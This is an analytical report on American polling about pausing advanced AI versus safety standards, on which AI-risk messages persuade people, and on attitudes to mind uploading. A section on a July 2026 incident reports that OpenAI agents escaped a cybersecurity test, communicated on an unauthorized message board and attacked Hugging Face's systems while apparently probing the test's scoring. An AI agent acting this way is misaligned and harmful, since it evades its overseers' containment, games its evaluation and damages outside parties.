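Voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, so hardly anyone objects to binding rules on developers. A smaller majority preferred the ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%, with 19% unsure. Most voters would therefore accept a halt if the only alternative was to leave developers alone.

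When asked to choose between standards and the ban, voters preferred standards by 66% to 21%. A large majority of those who want the government to act therefore preferred an action that lets development continue.

The AI Policy Institute asked the same people all three questions, so the results also limit how many can have chosen the ban over both no regulation and standards. At most 21% of voters did, a third of the 63% who preferred the ban to no regulation. At least 42% of all voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute thinks support for the ban looks more like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative" than a demand for prohibition, and its numbers support that reading.

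The 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation is close to the 64% to 68% who support a pause in yes-or-no polls that mention no alternative. Perhaps people who hear only about a pause compare it with leaving AI companies alone. If so, the yes-or-no polls measure much the same thing as the choice between a ban and no regulation, and support in them would also fall if pollsters offered standards as an alternative. Nobody can be sure of this, because the polls used different samples and wordings.

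### How fair was the choice?

The forced choices were probably somewhat unfair to the ban. Voters read that standards would require AI models to guard against two frightening dangers, whereas the ban option offered only research. A voter who believed the description of the standards would have little reason to want a ban, because the standards already seemed to keep AI under human control. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody knows how to meet such a standard for superintelligence. If they are right, an honest version of the standards option would also stop developers from building superintelligence. Voters in the survey were not given this argument.

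The word "ban" may also have put people off, since the other polls used the gentler word "pause". The order of the options could have had a small effect, because the winning option came second in all three pairs in the published wording. But order alone could hardly produce a 45-point lead.

The poll also made a weak case for no regulation. The AI Policy Institute writes that its central questions included the counterargument, but the published wording of these three only describes the options. It doesn't mention that rules could delay new medicines or help China. Support for the ban might have been lower than 63% if voters had heard a better case for leaving developers alone.

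If the survey followed its published order, voters had also answered a series of questions about AI's dangers before the forced choices. In one, they judged the statement that AI carries a serious risk of loss of control and Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. These questions would probably have made the option of no regulation less attractive. Their effect on the choice between the ban and the standards is harder to guess.

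### Who still wanted a ban

In the detailed results from the AI Policy Institute (2026), 13% of people with a college degree preferred the ban to standards, compared with 25% of those without one. But 63% of each group preferred the ban to no regulation. Education seems to affect how much people trust standards to work, or how much they fear a ban, but not how they feel about leaving AI unregulated. The Bryson Gillette survey also found a difference by education, with an immediate pause among the three most popular policies for people without a degree but not for graduates.

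Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer the ban to no regulation (73% versus 56%). Standards beat the ban by a wide margin in both parties, with only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans preferring the ban.

Older voters were much more worried about AI than younger voters but about equally likely to prefer the ban. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But 21% of the older group and 24% of the younger group preferred the ban to standards. Each age group contained only a few hundred people, so small differences mean little. Still, a campaign that made people more worried about AI would not necessarily make them prefer a pause to standards.

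The institute asked similar questions about a ban on local data centres. Voters preferred that ban to data centres with no AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. That is a drop of 19 points, compared with 42 for the ban on more powerful AI. People may dislike data centres for reasons that AI guardrails do not address, such as noise or electricity prices, so opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for pausing AI.

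### Why 82% agreed that AI should wait

In the same survey, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 8% disagreed. Taken literally, this is support for a conditional halt on superintelligence, the most popular version of a pause in any of these polls.

At least 48% of voters must have agreed with the statement and then chosen standards over the ban, which 21% preferred. Those answers are hard to reconcile, but a voter could hold both views for several reasons. The statement concerns only AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban would immediately stop anything more powerful than existing systems. The standards option also required that models not evade human control, which is roughly the requirement in the statement. And the statement is about what companies should do, not whether the government should make it illegal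 to do otherwise.

Part of the 82% comes from the question format. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when nobody mentions its costs, and few will openly argue for building a machine that its makers cannot control. In the same survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", even though respondents were not told how it would work.

The 82% figure is still useful to campaigners because it shows that the principle behind a safety pause is uncontroversial, including among Republicans, 83% of whom agreed. Voters disagree with pause campaigners about whether a ban is the way to apply that principle.

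### Opinions formed on the spot

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some poll answers about AI policy might be pseudo-opinions, which people make up during the poll about something they have hardly thought about. People want to be helpful, and "support" is an easy answer to a proposal that sounds careful. Such an answer can change completely with the next question.

The warning still applies, though probably less than it did. In the Bryson Gillette survey, only about half of adults had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, and about 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. Many of them gave an opinion on superhuman AI a few minutes after reading what it was.

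Contradictory answers are another sign that support may not be firm. Among the people who scored lowest on the survey's knowledge test, an immediate pause was the second most popular policy, but 39% supported unrestricted development. Some probably supported both, although the published figures do not show how many.

Pseudo-opinions are unlikely to explain the whole result. Large majorities have given similar answers to many pollsters, and Data for Progress found very few voters without an opinion on the Sanders–Casar bill. People seem to have a real and fairly stable sense that AI is moving too fast and that companies need stricter rules, and may be making up their minds on the spot only about the particular policy. That would explain why support for a pause varies so much from question to question, while support for some kind of control is high in nearly all of them.

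Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks danger from AI remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. The magazine suggests that opinion can change quickly after that. Voters in its poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Support for a pause could also change quickly after a serious accident, though alarmed people might favor standards instead, as most of the worried voters did in June 2026.

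### How much of the support is for a pause?

The best available estimate is that about a fifth of American voters prefer a pause to mandatory standards, and that at least another two fifths would accept a pause if the alternative were no regulation. The estimate comes from one online survey by an organisation that favours standards, and its margin of error is about four points.

Other results suggest the committed group could be larger. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 30% of adults said they never want superhuman AI built, and they presumably want at least a pause. In Verasight's poll, 36% strongly favoured a pause. Neither group had to choose between a pause and standards, so some of them might have chosen standards. It seems reasonable to estimate that between a fifth and a third of people want a pause for its own sake.

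The forced-choice questions also predate the public warnings of September 2026, in which researchers at leading AI companies said their work could kill everyone. Poll results on AI's pace have stayed steady, which gives little reason to expect a large change since then, but those polls did not cover standards.

People who prefer standards may also support a pause. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced AI while a new department writes its rules, so someone who wants standards could support the pause as a way to get them. The AI Policy Institute did not offer this combination. Data for Progress asked about the whole bill, so its 68% may be a better guide to how voters would judge a pause that ends in regulation.

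That support would be less firm for a pause that lasted decades or came with no promise of regulation at the end. Many people now prefer standards, and to keep a majority for such a pause, campaigners would have to persuade many of them that standards cannot keep superintelligence under control.

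## Which safety messages persuade people?

Americans respond more strongly to warnings about jobs and children than to warnings about human extinction. Warnings of catastrophe seem more credible when they rest on something AI has already done. In focus groups in August 2026, participants took catastrophic risk seriously after hearing how AI agents had broken into another company's systems. But none of these tests measured whether a message makes people prefer a pause to safety standards, which is the change pause campaigners most need.

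### Belief, support and action

A message about AI risk can change what people believe, which policies they support, or what they are willing to do, but these do not always change together. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports that participants in a message-testing firm's July 2026 focus groups supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

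People can also worry about AI without doing anything about it. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 39% of Americans were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 18% were optimistic. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but it still ranked only 29th out of 39. People who care more about 28 other issues are unlikely to campaign about AI.

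The tests of AI risk messages described below relied on what people said they thought or would do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that studies in other fields have found that a message's effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always match. Its own experiments measured some behaviour directly, such as donating a bonus or doing a clicking task to raise money, but they tested how well AI persuades people, not how well warnings about AI do.

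### Jobs and children against extinction

The best-known test compared messages about extinction with messages about everyday harms. The Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI risk, ran it with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

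The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The team wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

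This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high rating. Each respondent saw each message about three times on average, so the team had roughly 3,500 showings of each message.

Jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. The three children messages scored about equally, which suggests that the theme appealed to people rather than one particular phrase. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

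Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with harms that people already recognise and use the resulting pressure to win broader rules. They hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks.

### How much the ranking shows

The scores only rank the messages against one another, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them made people keener to act. The team did not include a group that saw no message, so the test cannot support the statement by Trippenbach and colleagues that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action". It supports the narrower claim that people found the messages about jobs and children more compelling than the others among the 18 tested.

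Three messages are also a small sample of what anyone could say about extinction. One message accounted for much of the mental health theme's low score, a first-person account of an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. Without it, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Better writing might have helped the existential risk messages too, although the team found that a message's theme mattered more than its tactic.

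The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In the detailed results, the theme ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction complicate the contrast between catastrophic and concrete risks. These weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality, which affects people now. The team thinks worries about global security may have raised the score. Another explanation is that people can picture a bomb or an engineered disease more easily than an AI takeover. If so, extinction messages may be less persuasive more because they are vague than because they are extreme.

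Messages about jobs also seem unlikely to get people to act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Children may therefore be the better theme for a campaign, even though jobs scored higher. Participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the press had linked to chatbots.

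The strongest evidence that nearby harms move people to act comes from local campaigns against data centres rather than from message testing. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), more than 800 community groups in 49 American states are organising against data centres over water, electricity prices and profits that go elsewhere. Local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. None of these groups is protesting against AI in general, so a campaign that recruits people over their water supply may lose them when it turns to superintelligence.

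Trippenbach and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own strategy, since public anger about harm to children could lead only to age restrictions on chatbots, which would do nothing about catastrophic risk. Even the broader rules they hope for are standards rather than a halt, and most voters already prefer standards, so their test is better evidence on how to win AI regulation than on how to win a pause.

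### Why extinction might be a hard message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. If the first is right, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then makes them defensive. All three explanations come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

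The reasons people give for their doubts lend less support to the first explanation. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample for their reasons. Among those who disagreed, 36% mentioned more important priorities, often climate change, about 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and about 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only about 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

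Those are ordinary disagreements about priorities, likelihood and timing. People don't always know why they hold a view, so fear of death may still play a part. But a campaigner who took the answers at face value would try to show that the danger is real and close, instead of avoiding the subject. The statement may have prompted the most common objection by comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

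Everyday harms seem to prompt more searches than extinction does. Trippenbach and colleagues found that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to September 2025, apart from a small peak when CAIS released its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. But news of a death naturally prompts searches, and the team warns that such interest may not last. In the team's own polling, around 60% of people said in several surveys that they worried about losing control of AI, about the same share as the 57% who were concerned about jobs in its five-country survey.

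### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics think extinction messages draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or promoted its benefits.

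Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about present harms, according to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Readers remained much more worried about present harms than about existential ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's study is better evidence on belief than the Seismic ranking, because it compared people who had read different headlines instead of asking which message people liked best. It also partly reconciles the two sides of the dispute, since everyday harms concern people more but extinction warnings still raise concern about extinction. A campaigner can use both messages without one cancelling the other's effect, at least among readers.

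The effect on institutions may be different, and experiments with headlines cannot show whether it is. The same review discusses Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms. A government office or research fund has a limited budget, so money spent on one risk may be unavailable for another even if the public cares about both.

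### How little an argument changes

In 2024 AI Impacts, a small research group, ran four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total and found that abstract arguments barely changed people's estimates of the danger (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or greatly reduce its power, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

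In the main poll of 500 people, 65% did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People gave high estimates before reading anything (24% on average, with a median of 11%), which is hard to reconcile with how few of them campaign on AI. Some probably meant their numbers less literally than the researchers took them.

Listing objections seems to have been enough to reverse the effect of the arguments in the AI Impacts polls. In the first poll, objections appeared beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. Estimates rose overall in the two polls that left the objections out. Forty people are too few to measure the effect well, but a pause campaign will face opponents, so campaigners should be wary of messages that have been tested only without counterarguments.

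AI Impacts also included a control, an "argument" for danger that consisted only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the real arguments but more than two of them, yet participants rated it the third most compelling. Asking people whether they find a message compelling is therefore a poor way to learn whether it changes their minds, which is another reason for caution about the Seismic ranking.

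*Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot study in which participants spent about three minutes with educational material on catastrophic risks. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These figures rely on people's own judgments of how much they had changed, and many participants can guess what answer an educator hopes for. When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after, most people's estimates stayed the same.

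### What a longer warning did

In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as if it were human changes people's views of it. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. They did this partly because results from a 2025 experiment by Palm and colleagues had suggested that stressing risks can shape how people see AI.

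Readers of the packet came to see AI's effect on society less positively and became less confident that tests can make AI safe. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the results fit a real change with how well they fit no change. For views of AI's effect on society, the results fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. For confidence in safety testing, they fit a change about 37 times better. The evidence was inconclusive on whether fear of losing control changed. For views on whether AI would replace human workers, the results fit no change about seven times better than a change.

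The loss of confidence in testing could matter most for a pause. A warning that made voters doubt safety standards might lead some of them to support a pause, or it might only make them want stricter tests. Hou and colleagues did not ask about either policy.

The testing result is less certain than it looks. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone received them in the same order, so some of the drop could have come from the questions. They also looked only at changes within the Doomsday group, so they did not show that the packet changed views more than an ordinary article would have.

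The main experiment suggests that campaigners need not worry much about whether to write that an AI "thinks" or "decides". Among the other 718 participants, human-like descriptions of AI made little or no difference to most views. An article's claims about AI seemed to matter more than this wording, at least straight after reading.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

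Engagious tested messages about AI risk in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, and again on 13 and 20 August. The sessions included dial tests, in which people turn a dial to rate a script moment by moment. The firm's summary does not give the number of participants or name a client. The scripts argued for safety rules, so the client probably favours them.

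The first script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and moved on to catastrophe. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build advanced AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

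The break-in was probably the main reason, though Engagious did not isolate its effect. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have disarmed people who already thought so. Participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, which scored much better. Participants who used AI had not thought it was making them dumber. The July and August groups were also small, so they could have differed for reasons unrelated to the script.

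Still, a real event counters two objections that people raised to the CAIS statement: that AI is not yet a threat and that it could not do such things. It also fits an exception that Trippenbach and colleagues make to their own advice. They think the 1983 television film *The Day After* could change opinion on nuclear war because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. AI risk had no such precedent when they ran their test in October 2025. The break-in is far less terrible than Hiroshima, but campaigners can now cite something that has happened, so extinction messages might do better than they did in that test.

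METR thought the agents in the break-in were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident supports the warning that AI agents can escape their limits, work together and attack outsiders while pursuing a mundane goal, but it doesn't show that AI aims to harm people. This narrower warning may be frightening enough. If a campaigner implied that the agents were trying to take over, an opponent could correct the story, and the AI Impacts polls suggest that hearing a rebuttal can undo an argument's effect.

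National polls on AI's pace show no clear jump after the break-in. Perhaps few people had heard of it, as was the case in the focus groups, or perhaps the story makes AI seem more dangerous without changing an opinion most people already held. Engagious did not test how long the effect lasted. People could forget an incident, or react less to it once they hear about several.

### Can people support safety rules without fearing catastrophe?

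The July groups supported six policies even without fearing catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more say for citizens over data centres.

This supports the advice to begin with everyday harms, if the goal is regulation. Parents who want safer chatbots and workers who distrust AI companies can back the same testing rules as someone who fears extinction. But the July script began with everyday harms, and Engagious found that it still needed a real example to make catastrophe plausible to conservatives.

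Support for a pause probably depends more on belief in catastrophe than support for standards does, because people who prefer a pause need some reason to think standards will fail. Fear of losing control is the obvious reason, though distrust of companies might be enough for some. None of the policies in the Engagious groups was a pause, so this is an inference.

### Promises of health and plenty

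Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, the kind opponents of regulation might use. It promised exponential improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of these claims. They also doubted that AI would solve its own energy problem or be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

A survey of American voters found a similar lack of enthusiasm. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports reactions to a statement by the technology investor Marc Andreessen that AI is possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. Only 32% agreed, and 31% disagreed. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement was that AI is undermining working people and putting a rich elite in power.

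More modest optimism can work. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* includes a German experiment with 862 people, in which a news-style article that stressed progress increased trust in AI compared with one that stressed risk. Trust in AI is not the same as opposition to rules, and Germans may react differently from Americans. Still, Engagious' script doesn't show that every message about AI's benefits will fail. Participants rejected miraculous claims, but they might have believed a doctor who described one patient whom AI had helped, for much the same reason that they believed the account of the break-in.

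### Which warnings work with whom

Authority alone seems to be a weak basis for a warning. Warnings from AI executives did not move conservatives, and the argument from expert opinion performed worst in the AI Impacts polls. One reader of those results suggested that the argument may have reassured participants, because it gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction, and many participants had begun with a higher number. The same experts might be more persuasive if they explained how something could go wrong.

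In the AI Impacts polls, the arguments that raised risk estimates most described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as dangerous tools or change that happens too fast. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent ranked lower. The differences were small and the polls were informal, but the results fit the other evidence that people believe a danger more readily when they can connect it to something they know.

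Responses in the Seismic test also differed by age and politics. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 preferred messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The test had only 1,063 people divided among many groups, so a campaign should test these patterns again before spending money on them.

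Trippenbach and colleagues recommend approaching two groups from their five-country survey first. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, fear for their own jobs and often join protests. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, vote and sign petitions, and worry about AI in warfare and politics. The researchers picked these groups partly because their members already take civic action. That is a sensible reason to start with them, but it doesn't show that a message would turn other people into activists.

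Conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation". They might more easily accept a pause that clearly limits what companies may build than one that depends on a large new agency, such as the department in the Sanders–Casar bill. Some liberals worried instead that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A halt could look safer than standards to people with these doubts, but only if they think it would be easier to enforce.

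China was a particular concern for conservative men. Some feared that the United States would restrain itself while China continued developing AI, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. For this audience, a credible account of the danger may not win support for a pause unless the proposal also covers China.

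## What do people think of mind uploading and similar aims?

Americans are divided over mind uploading and lean slightly against developing it. Yet in one informal poll, two thirds of respondents said they would choose to live for ever in good health, which is part of what advocates of uploading hope for. Many people seem to like this benefit but dislike uploading as a way to get it.

Researchers have studied opinion on uploading far less than opinion on AI. The evidence is one national survey, several psychological studies by a Helsinki team, and a doctoral project at the University of Nottingham. None of them presents uploading as a reason to pause AI, so they can only show how people react to the idea by itself.

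### A national survey

Brewer and Cuddy's *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* reports a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults. The survey firm Qualtrics drew them from online panels and filled quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. Respondents rated their support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system" from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

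Support for mind uploading averaged 1.72, a little below the midpoint of 2, while support for terraforming (making another planet habitable for humans) averaged 2.28. The standard deviation for uploading was 1.37, which gives a standard error of 1.37/√1,015, or about 0.043, and a 95% interval of 1.64 to 1.80. The lean against uploading is therefore small but probably real. Opinions on uploading were spread almost as widely as if equal numbers had chosen each of five answers, which would have given a standard deviation of 1.41.

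Brewer and Cuddy report averages instead of percentages, which makes their result hard to compare with the 64% to 68% of Americans who support a pause. Assuming a five-point scale, their average and standard deviation imply that between 17% and 52% of respondents supported uploading and between 31% and 74% opposed it. Support could reach 52% only if no supporter felt strongly and nobody chose the middle answer, so the true share is probably well below half.

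Respondents thought uploading was about as likely to be developed as terraforming, so disbelief does not seem to be the main reason they supported it less. On a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely), they rated uploading at 1.76 and terraforming at 1.72. Both ratings are on the likely side of the midpoint, and the difference could easily be chance. Everyone answered the uploading questions first, which may have affected the comparison.

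Men and younger people were more favourable to uploading, and people with higher incomes were less favourable. The best predictor of support was attention to science and technology news. Each step up a four-level scale, from not following it at all to following it very closely, was associated with 0.42 points more support. The predicted difference between the two ends is therefore about 1.3 points, more than twice the gap between uploading and terraforming. People who often watched science fiction were also more supportive. The survey can't show that news or films changed anyone's mind, since people who already like new technology may seek out both.

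### Judging a scientist who uploads himself

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) had people read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny machines. The machines replace his brain cells one at a time and copy each cell's function to a computer. When they finish, his body falls limp and he wakes up inside the computer. The readers then rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

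The team ran this with 952 people in four groups: 268 Americans from an online work site, two groups of visitors to a public library in Espoo, near Helsinki (160 and 221), and 303 Finnish students. All had volunteered, and the team thinks they were probably more curious and open-minded than average.

Some details of the story made no clear difference to readers' approval. In the first library group, the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain, and readers approved about equally of all four. In the second, it did not matter whether his heart kept beating after his brain stopped, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people who object are objecting to the transfer itself. With only about 40 readers per destination, though, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

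The same researchers later gave almost the same story to 1,007 English speakers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Average approval was about 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, whereas Brewer and Cuddy's respondents were slightly below it. The samples differ, since about 60% of the Prolific group had a degree and about two thirds were atheists or agnostics. The questions also differ, since someone can think a scientist has the right to experiment on himself and still not want anyone to develop the technology. Brewer and Cuddy's question is more relevant to a policy that would give the world time to create uploads.

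### Purity, disgust and science fiction

In all four groups from 2018, people who cared more about moral purity condemned the scientist more. The questionnaire measured this concern with statements about decency and chastity, and by asking how much violating purity makes an act wrong. Sensitivity to sexual disgust also predicted condemnation in the two groups where the team tested it. In the Prolific sample, it correlated more strongly with approval than any other trait did, at −0.32.

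Disgust at germs and dirt hardly mattered. The team had wondered whether the injection put readers off, so in later versions the scientist swallowed a capsule instead, and the main results stayed the same. Nobody has a good explanation for why sexual disgust matters more than disgust at dirt. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who are easily disgusted by sex may also dislike treating a person or a mind as an object.

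On average, participants did not find uploading very disgusting. When the team asked how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, from 1 to 7, the averages were between 2.7 and 2.9. Disgust and purity help to explain who objects most, but many people who were not very disgusted may have objected for other reasons. Even the team's best models explained only about a third of the variation in approval, and among the students the model explained only 9%.

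Fans of science fiction approved of uploading more in every group. Brewer and Cuddy found much the same with a different question and a more representative sample, so this is one of the more reliable results on uploading. Familiarity may make the idea seem less strange, even though many of the stories are grim, such as an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man keeps uploaded people as servants. But people who enjoy such stories may already be more open to odd ideas.

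Studies differ on whether science fiction explains the gap between men's and women's views. Finnish men approved of the scientist more than Finnish women did, but the gap disappeared once the team accounted for interest in science fiction. In the American survey, men were more supportive even after Brewer and Cuddy accounted for how much science fiction people watched.

### Death and the afterlife

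If uploading appeals to people as a way of not dying, those who fear death most should approve of it most. The 2018 research gives this some support. In the second library group, each extra point of death anxiety on a seven-point scale went with about 0.15 points more approval. The link weakened when the team added sexual disgust to the model, and in the final model it could have been due to chance.

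Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, and infer that readers saw uploading as prolonging life. That result is doubtful, because all four statements in their measure favour a right to suicide and the paper describes higher scores as greater acceptance. On that reading, people who accept suicide were also readier to accept uploading. Either way, the link disappeared when the team accounted for moral values.

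In the Prolific sample, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that approval of mind uploading averaged 4.58 among people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among those who were unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who expect to survive death have less need for uploading but, as the paper points out, not needing something is different from thinking it wrong. Believers may also feel that uploading usurps a decision that belongs to God.

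People who felt strongly that their lives mattered in the scheme of things approved less, whatever they believed about the afterlife. Perhaps they already expect to leave something behind. The correlation was only −0.19, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so this finding is a weak basis for any message.

### Does religion matter?

Findings differ on whether religion predicts people's attitudes to uploading. Among the 268 Americans in the 2018 research, people who scored higher on a scale of religious practice and commitment condemned the scientist more, even after the team accounted for purity and science fiction. In the first Finnish group, religion no longer made a difference once the team accounted for moral values. Brewer and Cuddy asked Americans how important religion was to them and found that their answers did not predict support for uploading.

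The contrast between religious America and secular Finland can't explain this, because two of the conflicting samples are American. The wording of the questions is a more likely cause. The story describes a man whose body collapses permanently, which raises questions about souls, suicide and who may decide when a life ends. Brewer and Cuddy mention only a technology, which a religious person may not connect with those questions. They also use a single question about how important religion is, but people's views may depend more on a particular belief, such as belief in an afterlife, than on how devout they are.

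The findings on politics also conflict. Conservatives in the Prolific sample were somewhat more opposed to uploading, but ideology made no difference in Brewer and Cuddy's survey. Their survey deserves more weight for predicting Americans' first reactions, because its sample is much larger than the American part of the 2018 research and closer to the population. The story may better predict reactions after people learn that uploading could destroy the original brain. Religious people might then become more opposed, and even in the mostly secular Prolific sample, believers and non-believers differed by about two thirds of a point.

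### Does uploading appeal to schemers?

Some AI safety researchers worry that callous people would be especially keen to upload themselves and would use their new abilities to dominate others. In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) tested part of this worry with the Prolific sample. They predicted in advance that people with psychopathic tendencies would approve more of the scientist. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they simplified their statistical model.

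They then tested Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate people and plan coldly for one's own advantage, and found stronger evidence of a link. But they chose this trait after the planned analysis gave disappointing results, so another team should repeat the test. The correlation with approval was also only 0.18, so differences in Machiavellianism account for about 3% of the differences in approval. People who score high on the trait may be slightly more favourable to uploading than others, but most of those who approve of it need not be especially manipulative.

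People who thought it acceptable to harm one person to save several were also more likely to approve of uploading. This link was stronger, with a correlation of 0.26. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that such people may see death as a waste of happiness. It's also possible that they are just less bound by rules about what one may do to a human body.

### The reasons people give

The Helsinki studies provide little evidence of what people would want from uploading. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) asked 128 people to rank the attractions and dangers of uploading. Participants first spent an average of 71 minutes on a website that told the stories of two uploaded men, with clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. They then ranked their top three from each list, with three points for first place, two for second and one for third.

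Being there for loved ones after death scored highest, with 165 points, followed by greater happiness and well-being (98), freedom from physical pain (81), and continuing to learn (75). The possible survival of humanity scored 48 and better cognitive abilities 32, though supporters of the upload rationale care most about these two.

The worries were spread more evenly. Mental abuse or torture came first with 95 points, followed by life losing its meaning with 71. Hacking and being merely a copy had 66 each, and conflict with religious beliefs and who would own one's mind had 64 each. Torture, hacking and ownership all concern who controls an uploaded mind, and together they received nearly a third of the points, more than religious conflict did.

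These rankings partly reflect the clips, which show uploads in danger and a man who learns he is only a copy. The study had no comparison group that answered without watching them. People could also choose only from lists Thornton had written, though in free answers they again most often mentioned staying close to the people they loved.

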